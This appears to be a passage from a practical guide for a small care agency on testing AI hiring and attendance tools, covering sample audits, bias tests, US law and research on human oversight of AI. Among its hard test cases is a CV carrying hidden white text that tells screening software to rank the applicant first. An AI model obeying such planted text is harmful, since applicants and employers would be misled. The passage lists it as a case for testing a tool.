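The office assistant draws 120 of last year's 300 applications at random and removes the names and Tool A's ranks. The draw is random because a manager picking from memory would choose the very strong and very weak applications. The manager and a senior carer then read all 120 separately, against a written list of what the job requires, and mark each person suitable or unsuitable. This takes each of them six hours, at three minutes an application. They discuss the cases where they differ and set aside any they can't settle.

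People who judge the same CVs should expect to differ quite often. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four language models as screeners on 210 invented CVs for 14 jobs in India. They deliberately varied the CVs by adding or removing specific qualifications, yet the 15 specialists who checked them agreed with the intended assessments only 81% of the time on average. A tool that disagrees with the manager on a case like these hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

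Suppose the two readers agree that 60 of the 120 people are suitable. To keep the counting simple, assume that Tool A labels each person suitable or unsuitable, as in the earlier example. The manager runs the tool on all 120 and counts how many of the 60 suitable people it labels unsuitable, since she might wrongly turn those people down because of the tool.

If the answer is none, that's encouraging, but the error rate may still be above zero. A tool that wrongly labelled 5% of suitable people would still assess 60 of them without a mistake about 4.6% of the time (0.95 to the power of 60). So the manager can be roughly 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%. After any test with no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives this upper limit approximately. To rule out an error rate above 1% with the same confidence, she would need to test about 300 suitable applicants without a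 mistake, and the agency gets fewer than that in a year.

If Tool A mislabels 3 of the 60, her best estimate of the rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 14%. Even this rough estimate is better evidence than the 8% of all applicants assumed in earlier examples, which was a guess.

The test has to include 60 suitable people. If only 10 of the 60 applications come from suitable people, she has only 10 cases in which to check for false rejections, and finding none is still compatible with a false rejection rate of about 26%.

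The manager can compare the tool's results with her own first marks. If she initially turned down 6 of the 60 and Tool A turned down 3, the tool may do better than she does alone. The comparison makes her look a little better than she is, because she helped decide the right answers.

### Repeating, reordering and rewording

Some tools, especially chatbots, can give different results for identical input. To check for this, the manager submits 20 applications five times each, starting a new conversation every time, and counts how many applications get more than one result. Those applicants would be accepted or rejected partly by chance.

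The order of the applications can also matter. When Roy and colleagues showed the models two CVs at a time, all four picked the stronger one more often if it came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and both chose the stronger CV less than half the time when it came first. With four CVs, the best one did best when it came last. If the agency's manager ever asks Tool C to pick five CVs out of twenty, she should shuffle them, ask again and check whether it picks the same five.

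Applicants can also be lucky or unlucky in how they word their CVs. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) examines what happens when a CV's wording changes but the applicant's competence doesn't. Two simple keyword-matching methods changed their result in 4% and 5% of cases. Two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, were better than both methods at recognising competence, but being more accurate didn't make a model more stable. The paper rightly warns against concluding that keyword matching is the better way to screen people, since even a tool that rejected everybody would be perfectly stable.

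Whether a tool gives scores or yes-or-no answers affects what a test can detect. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, and the average score from one model, MiniMax-M3, fell from 72.0 to 59.5. But when they asked the same model for a simple yes or no, it shortlisted both versions every time. If Tool A can show scores, the manager should test with those, because a missing qualification can lower the score without changing the yes-or-no answer. She then has to find the right cut-off herself. The cut-off that best matched a model's own yes-or-no answers ranged from 53 to 73 across the four models, so one taken from another product could be badly wrong. Roy and colleagues recommend a small pilot for each job.

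### Changing one detail at a time

In a paired test, the firm submits two applications that are identical except for one detail, such as the applicant's first name. The applicant in the iTutorGroup case did this when she applied again with a later date of birth. Borderline applications work best, because a very strong or very weak one will probably get the same result either way.

Suppose the manager makes 60 pairs, with a man's name on one copy and a woman's on the other. In 48 pairs both copies get the same result, so those pairs are no help in working out which sex the tool favours. In the other 12, the copy with the woman's name does worse 10 times and the copy with the man's name does worse twice. If the name made no difference, each of those 12 results would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2, in either direction, would be 158 in 4,096, or about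 0.04. This probability is called a p-value, and researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as a sign that the difference is not due to luck alone.

There are some traps here:

- If identical copies already get different results, some of the 12 changes may have nothing to do with the name. The manager should run the repeat test first.
- Testing many details makes a false alarm more likely. With five separate tests, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 by luck alone is about 23%.
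- Some details are hard to isolate. If she adds a four-year career gap, the applicant either loses four years of experience or becomes four years older. One way round this is to make two versions, one for each, and see whether both do worse.

Age is easier to signal, since the tester can change the year someone left school without altering any of their care work. Paired tests also suit a small firm because it doesn't need to know the sex, race or age of any real applicant.

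### What recent audits of hiring models found

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran paired tests on a larger scale than any small firm could. They tested 14 language models on invented applicants for real entry-level jobs in the US. Each model was given 24,024 pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. For each applicant, the model answered yes or no to a phone interview.

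The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points an earlier field experiment found among large American employers. Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. The 2023 model also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most of the newer ones favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points.

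Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. That may be right, but they tested only one model from 2023, so they have little evidence about the earlier generation. The results do show that a firm can't guess the direction of a tool's bias from what it has read about older ones.

Roy and colleagues, by contrast, found no statistically significant link between surnames and scores or shortlisting when they compared surnames from India's protected castes and tribes with other surnames. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since they covered different countries, groups and models. Sample size also matters, because with 24,024 pairs even a gap of less than one point can be statistically significant. An average gap near zero can also hide large differences between individuals. One model gave "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy" the same score of 85, but after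 the researchers removed two qualifications from the CV, it scored them 55 and 78. In other cases the difference went the other way. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also used identical CVs with different names, and reports several gender biases in the models' recommendations.

A tool can treat every group alike and still be bad at choosing people. Castleman (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found that many models couldn't consistently pick the better-qualified candidate and didn't reliably decline to choose between equally qualified candidates. When Roy and colleagues had models check CVs against a list of qualifications, the share of missing requirements they detected ranged from 26% to 87%. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) reports more favourable results for general-purpose models, with decent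 performance at classifying CVs. It compares them with a specialised hiring model, so a buyer should check who sells that model before relying on the comparison.

None of this transfers directly to Tool A, whose supplier may use a different model or add its own instructions. But the manager can use the audits to judge what her own tests would miss. In Gao and colleagues' test of the 2023 model, the name changed the decision in only 5.8% of pairs. At that rate, 60 pairs would give the agency three or four changes. Even if all four went against the same group, the p-value would be 0.125. A small firm's paired test can therefore expose a crude fault, such as the age rule that the EEOC alleged at iTutorGroup. The agency has to rely on the supplier to detect a gap of two percentage points, since the supplier could run thousands of pairs in an afternoon.

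### Hard cases and a silent run

Some situations are too rare to turn up in a random sample of 120, so the manager should write a few herself:

- an applicant with ten years of care work abroad and no local certificate;
- a CV that arrives as a photograph;
- a CV with hidden white text telling the software to rank the applicant first;
- for Tool B, a carer with six absences, all for jury service.

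She should list these results separately from the error rate. She chose the cases because they were difficult, so failing two out of four doesn't mean the tool gets half of all applications wrong. She learns from the failures which applications she should never leave to the tool.

The last test is a silent run, in which the tool processes live applications but nobody sees its output until the decisions are final. This can uncover problems that tests on old files can't, such as a new application form whose answers never reach the tool. The manager already reads every application before she opens the ranking, so she only has to keep the ranking closed until she has filled the posts. Then she rereads the applications on which her judgment and Tool A's ranking differed most.

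At 300 applications a year, a three-month silent run covers about 75 people. Tool B would raise only about 10 flags in that time, so the manager would learn more by running it on last year's attendance records. A silent run still processes applicants' data, so privacy law may apply even though the output affects nobody.

### Comparing groups in a small firm

At the strict level of safeguards, the agency also has to compare selection rates between groups. Suppose 20 men and 20 women apply, and the tool passes 10 of the men (50%) and 7 of the women (35%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule. If the tool had passed one more woman, the ratio would have been 0.80, which meets the rule.

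Fisher's exact test, which free online calculators can run, gives the probability of a gap at least this big if sex made no difference. For 10 in 20 against 7 in 20, that probability, called the p-value, is about 0.52, so a tool whose results were unaffected by sex would produce a gap at least this big about half the time.

This doesn't show that the tool treats men and women equally. With so few people, the true difference could plausibly be anything from about 15 percentage points in women's favour to 45 in men's. If the same percentages came from 200 men and 200 women, the p-value would be about 0.003, and luck would be a poor explanation.

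Even a full year of applications may not settle the question. In the agency's earlier test, Tool A put 24 of 200 women and 6 of 100 men in its top 30. The ratio for men is 0.50, far below four-fifths, but the p-value is about 0.15. Given this result, the manager should look at the men's applications, especially the ones just outside the top 30. She might find that the tool gives points for a phrase that appears more often in women's CVs and has nothing to do with the job, which a statistical test would not reveal.

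With large samples, by contrast, the four-fifths rule can miss a real gap. If 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women pass in a supplier's audit, the ratio of their pass rates is 0.90, above the rule's 0.80 threshold. But the gap is almost certainly not due to luck, and 500 more women would have passed at the men's rate.

### The four-fifths rule and US federal law

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. The EEOC may soon withdraw much of its version. On 16 October 2026 it sent the White House a final rule for review that would remove the parts it calls "interpretive", which probably include the advice on how to identify unequal results between groups and how to validate tests. The National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*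 (2026) reports that the EEOC planned to finish the rule in November and have it take effect in January 2027. Employers' existing obligations generally stay in place until the rule is published and takes effect, so employers should check whether that has happened.

The underlying law won't change if those parts go. Disparate impact means a practice applies to everyone equally but excludes a larger share of one group. Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination by race, sex, religion and national origin, makes employers justify such a practice as job-related and necessary for the business. It covers employers with at least 15 staff, including the agency.

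The Justice Department wants courts to read that law much more narrowly. In its opinion of 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel argues that an employer should be liable only when a disparity points to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It would presume that ordinary selection procedures are job-related. It also objects to the burden of validation studies, for which the guidelines list between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of study. A 25-person firm might share that objection. But the opinion doesn't have the force of law, and employers can still be liable for disparate impact, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out. Nor does the opinion address age discrimination, which a separate law covers.

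A rejected applicant is now more likely than the federal government to challenge the agency over disparate impact. The EEOC has stopped investigating such cases, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. It will probably keep issuing letters that allow people to sue on their own, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Guidance* (2026). Gao and colleagues note that in June a federal judge ruled that Workday, a recruitment software supplier, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. Fourteen state attorneys general have also affirmed that disparate-impact liability remains enforceable, and Illinois and New Jersey have rules that address AI tools directly.

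The Office of Legal Counsel worries most that employers who watch these numbers will start choosing people by race to improve them. Title VII already forbids a firm from adjusting scores or setting different cut-offs by race or sex. The opinion discusses a case in which the Supreme Court held that New Haven, Connecticut, acted unlawfully when it threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better.

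Testing on old applications lowers that risk, because nobody has yet won or lost a job because of the results. Some risk remains, since the Office considers even a neutral-looking change discriminatory if its aim is to alter the racial balance. If the manager finds that Tool A rewards an irrelevant phrase, she should remove the phrase because it is irrelevant, and record that reason. It is worth asking a lawyer before comparing results between groups, partly because a lawyer's involvement may help keep the analysis confidential in a lawsuit.

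### Deciding whether the tool passes

The manager writes down what counts as a pass before she runs any test, as with the cut-offs for influence and stakes. The table lists suggested pass rules for each level of safeguards. An "error" here is an output that would hurt someone, such as an "unsuitable" label on a suitable applicant or a flag on a carer who deserves no warning.

| Level | Pass | Fix and retest | Reject |
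|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No harmful error in about ten cases | An error that a setting or clearer instructions could prevent | The same error after the fix |
| Standard | At most 1 error in 60, and at most 1 of 20 repeated cases changes | 2 to 5 errors, or 2 to 4 repeated cases change | More than that, or a second failure |
| Strict | No errors in 60, at most 1 of 20 repeated cases changes, no paired test with a p-value below 0.05, a job-related explanation for any group ratio below 0.80, and supplier evidence for this kind of job | 1 to 3 errors, or any other condition not met | More than 3 errors, or a second failure |

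A firm might reasonably choose other numbers, but it should know how often they would let a bad tool pass or flag a good one. Under the standard rule, a tool with a true error rate of 8% would pass only about 4% of the time. Even a good tool, with a true error rate of 1%, would make at least one mistake in 60 cases about 45% of the time, so under the strict rule a single error leads to a fix and a retest instead of a rejection.

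The retest needs new cases. If the manager keeps changing settings until Tool A gets the original 60 right, she will have fitted the tool to those 60 people and learned little about how it will perform on next year's applicants. She can draw a second set from the 180 applications left over from last year.

Suppose Tool A's three errors all involve people with foreign care certificates, and the supplier has a setting that makes the tool recognise those certificates. The manager turns it on and tests Tool A on 60 new suitable applicants, and it makes no errors. Tool A now meets one of the strict conditions, but she still has to check the rest.

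Tool B does less well. It flags four of 60 monthly attendance records that deserve no warning, all because it counts jury service and hospital appointments as ordinary absences. After the agency starts entering the reason for each absence, Tool B makes one error on 60 new records. The same 25 people appear in both sets, so this is weaker evidence than records from 60 different people would provide. Tool B passes at the standard level but not the strict one, so the manager can use its flags when the worst outcome is a first warning. When a carer's job is at risk, she works from the attendance record and ignores the flag.

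## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Even after the fix, Tool B wrongly flagged one attendance record in 60. The agency's 25 staff generate 300 monthly records a year, so the manager can expect about five wrong flags, which the agency relies on her to spot. When researchers put many people in her position, some copied a tool's bias almost exactly, while others resisted wrong scores that nobody had warned them about.

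### People with a tool, people alone and the tool alone

The broadest evidence comes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well people did with the AI's help. In nearly all of them, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. People did better with the AI's help than without it, but on average they did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

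Two tasks from one of the studies show how this can happen. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they got 55% right alone and 69% with the AI's help. The AI alone got 73%, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. When people classified photographs of birds, they got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI's help, while the AI alone again got 73%.

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Their overall results fit this hypothesis. People and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

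The agency's test of Tool A shows how hard it is to improve on a better tool. Among 60 suitable applicants, the manager at first turned down 6 and the tool turned down 3. If those were nine different people, the two decisions differed on nine applicants, and the tool's was correct for six of them. To beat the tool, the manager would have to choose correctly for at least seven of the nine, while tossing a coin would get four and a half right on average.

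Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the review for generative AI, such as chatbots, in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). It covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review, and finds the same pattern. Adding AI improved people's performance by an average of 0.53 standard deviations, roughly enough to lift an average performer above 70% of people working alone. But people with AI still did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

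That second result is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. In addition, AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Some of the earlier evidence also shows no loss. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 review found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023.

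The relevant comparison depends on what the firm would do otherwise. The agency wouldn't let Tool B issue warnings by itself, so the manager mainly needs to know whether she decides better with its flags than without them. On average, the evidence favours using them. But average accuracy doesn't show who is harmed by the remaining mistakes, which is the subject of the next two experiments.

### Reviewers who followed biased recommendations

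In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the US to choose applicants for 16 jobs, including home health aide. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people. Two applicants were white men and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men, and other readers had already rated these four work histories about equally good. The fifth applicant was clearly unqualified.

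Participants made their first set of choices without AI, then saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Without AI, or with neutral AI, they chose white and non-white applicants at similar rates. When the severely biased AI recommended only white applicants for well-paid jobs, about 90% of participants' selections contained more white applicants than non-white ones. When it recommended only non-white applicants, about 90% of selections contained more non-white applicants. The figures for low-paid jobs, including home health aide, were around 85%.

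Moderate bias had less effect on the selections, but participants followed it even more closely. For well-paid jobs, the AI moderately biased towards white applicants favoured them about 74% of the time, and participants favoured them 75% of the time. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Even some people who called the recommendations poor or unimportant shifted their choices a long way towards them, so a manager who says she ignores a tool may still be influenced by it.

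The four applicants in the experiment were equally good, so following the AI never meant choosing a worse one, and a participant could reasonably have used it to break a tie. The bias was also hard to see in a single set of CVs, since an unbiased tool might happen to recommend two white men. The results show that reviewers pass on a tool's preference between equally good applicants, but not that they would turn down a good carer for a bad one on its advice.

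Some participants may also have been careless. They picked the unqualified applicant in about 15% of the original trials, although the AI never recommended him. The researchers excluded those trials, but people paid to complete an online task may still have read less carefully than an employer would.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much borrowed money to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

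A third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate, but that group followed it as much as the second group followed the fair one.

Neither group followed its AI closely. Even when the AI clearly graded one applicant higher, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, close to chance. Most would have earned more by accepting every recommendation. Yet the generic AI changed who got chosen, as the professionals favoured women without AI but men with the generic AI. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the preference for Germans.

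People followed the AI closely in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, while Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals in theirs were too reluctant to follow it. People's independence did not remove the bias in either experiment. A reviewer can reject many of a tool's recommendations and still pass on its bias, because she may be rejecting them for reasons unrelated to the bias.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

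Reviewers can also override a good recommendation and make a worse decision. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged recruiters to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred.

After the firms introduced the test, new workers stayed longer. This mattered because half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, and the firms spent the first weeks training them. Among workers who left, those with green ratings stayed 12 days longer on average than those with yellow ratings, who stayed 18 days longer than those with red.

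The researchers also looked at 445 recruiters and counted an exception whenever one hired a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job, or a red applicant ahead of a yellow or green one. Recruiters who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. The opposite would be expected if they made exceptions because they had noticed something the test missed. They might have been choosing workers who would leave sooner but get more done, but where the firms measured output per hour, the researchers found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers.

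The comparison is between recruiters, so it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake. The researchers also didn't see job offers, so if all the green applicants had turned the job down, a recruiter who then hired a yellow one would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. They tried to limit this problem, but they didn't randomly assign how much freedom each recruiter had.

The result also depends on the quality of the test. The test at these firms predicted how long people would stay, so ignoring it often led to worse hires. If Tool A gave higher scores for an irrelevant phrase, a manager who frequently overruled it might hire better carers than one who trusted it.

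### Screeners who resisted faulty scores

The best evidence that reviewers can catch a tool's mistakes comes from an accident at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline, where staff decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used public records to score each case from 1 to 20. If a child's risk of being removed from home scored 18 or more, staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

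The county later discovered that a fault had been feeding the tool wrong information. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

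Unlike the participants in the hiring experiments, they had heard the caller, while the tool had no access to the call, and they could look at the original records. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* cites their access to the correct child-welfare history as one reason they could make better decisions.

The decisions had real consequences, and staff didn't know that anyone would study their response to wrong scores. However, most of the faulty scores were close to the correct ones, so the study is weaker evidence of how staff would handle a serious failure. The researchers also judged each score against what the tool should have calculated, so they can show that staff resisted faulty scores but not that each child was safer as a result.

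### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias leads to what De-Arteaga and colleagues call errors of commission and omission. The agency's manager makes an error of commission if she issues a warning because Tool B flagged a carer, even though the rota shows that the carer was on jury service. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks another carer's serious attendance problem because Tool B didn't flag it.

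The EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to help human overseers remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that this is enough. The deployer controls many of the technical, psychological and social causes of automation bias, such as how the work is organised. The Joint Research Centre's experiment supports their doubts, because people followed the discriminatory AI no less than the fair one even when warned directly that it could discriminate.

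Anchoring is a different problem, in which a number seen first pulls later judgements towards it. If the manager sees Tool B's score of 80 before she opens the attendance record, she may start from 80 and adjust too little, even if she thinks the tool is poor. This could explain why people in Wilson and colleagues' experiment who gave the AI low ratings still followed it. But participants saw the CVs and the recommendations together, so the experiment can't separate anchoring from trust.

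Reviewers also override selectively. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. For violent offences, the judges tended to accept mistakenly lenient recommendations but discount mistakenly harsh ones. Similarly, a manager at the agency might investigate every flag against a carer she likes and sign off the rest without checking.

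The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which people give a tool too little weight, often after seeing it make a mistake. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of radiologists who undervalued an AI's predictions, so the predictions didn't improve their average performance. The type of task may affect which bias is stronger. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias where someone could in principle check the answer, as with a fault in an aircraft, and algorithm aversion in predictions of how people will behave. Checking why a carer was absent is closer to finding a fault, while guessing who will make a good carer is closer to predicting behaviour.

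People rely more on a tool when they are short of time or the task is complex. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops didn't measure how many errors the experts caught, but at that speed a reviewer can do little more than glance at each answer.

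When errors are rare, reviewers have little reason to look for them. If about five of Tool B's 40 flags a year are undeserved, the manager can sign everything and be right seven times in eight. If a better version also raises 40 flags and only one is undeserved, she will be right 39 times in 40. The improvement is good for the carers overall, but it gives her less practice at finding mistakes and makes checking feel more like a waste of time.

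Fear of blame can make a reviewer more or less likely to defer to a tool. The EDPS observed that people may not dare to override a system that could later prove right. But De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which making people socially accountable for their decisions reduced automation bias. The effect may depend on which decisions people expect to have to justify. If the agency's owner asks the manager to justify only her overrides, agreeing with Tool B is the safe choice, but the manager has a reason to check the flags if she also has to explain the warnings she issues.

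### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, uses findings like these to criticize the law more broadly in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that many policies depend on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, although the evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably. He argues that these policies also do harm, because the promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a flawed tool that might otherwise have met more resistance.

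He argues that oversight also lets the people who chose a tool, and the company that sold it, blame an unfair decision on the employee who was supposed to prevent it. Suppose Tool B's supplier knows that the tool miscounts hospital appointments but advises customers to "review all flags". If the agency then wrongly warns a carer, the supplier can say that the manager should have noticed the error.

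Green wants public bodies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that any human oversight they propose will work, before the public reviews and approves their plans. He doesn't conclude that algorithms should decide alone. Walter (2023) applies a similar standard to oversight under the EU AI Act, arguing that deployers should use human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand.

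In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched ten flights of a simulated delivery drone and chose what to do when something went wrong. An AI let some people choose from all six options and narrowed the choice to four, two or one for others. People with only one option felt less responsible for a crash, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

The experiment measured how responsible people felt, not whom others would blame, and had no real stakes. It still shows how an organisation can give someone a formal role in a decision without that person feeling they have a choice. Participants could reject every option, but that wouldn't have saved the drone, and they did it less than 2% of the time. The researchers warn that such "pseudo-choices" can turn an overseer into a scapegoat.

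### Replies to Green

De-Arteaga and colleagues' findings most directly challenge the general claim that people can't oversee algorithms. If Allegheny County had let the tool decide alone, nobody would have been there to question the faulty scores. They conclude that full automation is risky and that organisations should give staff enough autonomy to disagree. Their findings do little to support a law that requires a human reviewer but not the conditions that make review effective.

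A second group of researchers accepts that oversight often fails but blames the way organisations arrange it. Gaube and colleagues want firms to judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They say its possible jobs include catching errors and taking over when a system fails. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues cite Sterz and colleagues, who propose that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own actions and the intention to do the job properly. An exhausted manager, for example, may lack control over her own actions even if she has full authority.

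Accuracy isn't the only reason to involve a person. *Better together* also connects human oversight with fairness, which it takes to mean more than avoiding discrimination. A carer who faces a warning may reasonably want to explain herself to someone who can respond, even if that person is no more accurate than Tool B. This is a good reason to have a conversation, but not to claim that the conversation makes the tool safe.

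The two sides agree on more than they seem to. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* accepts that oversight can work but calls for testing it, because people in many settings supervise AI badly. The two sides disagree mainly about what to do when nobody has evidence that oversight works. Green would hold the tool back, while many defenders of oversight would try to improve the human review.

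For the agency, Green's rule makes more sense when the stakes are high. If the manager has no evidence that she catches Tool B's mistakes, she shouldn't rely on its flags to dismiss anyone. She can reasonably use the tool for a first warning while she collects that evidence, as long as she talks to each carer beforehand. Green's warning about blame applies in both cases, because the agency chose the tool and can't make the manager's signature its only protection for staff.

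### Conditions that help reviewers

The clearest difference between the successes and failures is whether the reviewer had information that the tool lacked. Allegheny's staff had the phone call and the correct records. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the researchers deliberately gave the AI only information about applicants that the professionals could also see, so a professional who disagreed was just weighing the same facts differently. The agency's manager gets information that Tool B lacks when she hears a carer's explanation, but if she only rereads the attendance record, she is in much the same position as those professionals.

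Extra information helps only if the reviewer uses it well. The recruiters Hoffman and colleagues studied had CVs and interviews as well as the test, yet those who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. A reviewer may give too much weight to a confident handshake or a shared hobby. The information has to bear on whether the tool is wrong, as a jury summons does when it explains an absence the tool counted against someone.

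Reviewers also need time to find and use the information. None of the main studies tested the effect of time alone, so they don't show how much time is enough. A sensible minimum is the time it takes to read the original material and ask one question about it, which for Tool B may mean waiting until the carer comes off shift.

The case for judging independently first rests more on reasoning than on these experiments. A manager who writes down her view before seeing the tool's score can't anchor on it, and any disagreement with the tool becomes visible. But people tend to stick to what they have written, so she may dismiss good advice, as the radiologists did, which matters most when the tool is better than she is. Judging first is therefore good protection against a bad tool, but she also needs a reason to reconsider when the tool is good.

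Feedback should help reviewers learn when to reconsider. In follow-up interviews, some professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never found out whether their decisions or the AI's had been right, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. But practice alone may not help. The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

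The evidence on explanations is mixed in other ways too. In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 update, people gained more from AI that explained its output, but this came from comparing separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways. An explanation such as "flagged for six absences" is useful if it tells the manager what to check, but it could also make a wrong flag more persuasive.

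Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising. In the 2026 update, they did better together when they handled different parts of a task. This finding also comes from comparing experiments, and the earlier review contained only three that had divided the work in advance. But dividing the work suits Tool B well, because software can count absences more reliably than a busy manager, and the manager can find out why they happened.

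### How far the findings apply to an owner-manager

Few of the people in these studies worked in a firm like the agency. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, 88% of the professionals came from companies with more than 50 employees. An owner-manager of a small firm may know the job from doing it. She also has to cover the shift herself if a new carer leaves, so she has more reason to choose carefully than someone paid a few dollars to judge invented CVs.

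Some evidence suggests these differences matter. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people recruited through online work platforms gained less from AI than others did. The university admissions officers described earlier, who reviewed applicants' own materials as part of their job, were barely affected by which score they saw. So the 90% figure from Wilson and colleagues' experiment is a poor estimate of how often an owner-manager would follow Tool A.

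But expertise doesn't guarantee that reviewers will resist an AI's bias. Hiring experience gave no detectable protection in that experiment, and the Joint Research Centre's professionals passed on the AI's bias even though they often went against its recommendations. Owner-managers also have weaknesses that a larger firm can reduce. They may review applications late at night, and nobody else may ever check their decisions.

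She gets better feedback in one respect than the recruiters in Hoffman and colleagues' study, who probably didn't supervise the people they hired. She will soon know whether a new carer turns up on time and is kind to clients. But she hires only 10 people a year and learns nothing about those she rejects. If she overrules Tool A for two of the 10 and both turn out well, she may conclude that her judgement is better than the ranking, even though the two applicants she passed over might have done just as well.

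The findings therefore apply differently to the agency's two main tools. With Tool B, the manager resembles the hotline staff, because she can check the original record and ask a carer what happened. If she does so, she has a good chance of catching an undeserved flag. Her main weakness is that she knows everyone involved, so she may look harder for excuses for some carers than for others.

With Tool A, her position is closer to that of the participants in the hiring experiments. She spends about three minutes on each application from a stranger, and often has no information beyond what the tool processed. Her knowledge of care work should help her recognise a strong applicant whom the tool has ranked too low, but it won't show her that the tool ranks one group slightly higher among equally good applicants. Only comparing results across many applicants can reveal that.

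## Setting up human review that can change a decision

The agency's manager can check Tool B's flags against facts the tool lacks, but she can seldom check Tool A's ranking this way, so she needs a separate procedure for each. Both procedures must leave her free to overrule the tool and give her enough time and information to know when she should.

### What officials expect of a reviewer

In Colorado, a person can ask for "meaningful human review" of an adverse decision that a covered tool influenced, to the extent commercially reasonable. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology* lists the Act's requirements for the reviewer, who must be trained and have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence, such as the application itself, and can't default to the tool's output. The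 reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind it.

The Attorney General's rules go further. Staney quotes the adopted text as saying that AI "may not assist" in this review. The October draft was slightly more lenient. It allowed help from software that only summarises, organises or translates information, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). The agency doesn't need to work out what the difference means in practice, because its manager can read the originals without using Tool C.

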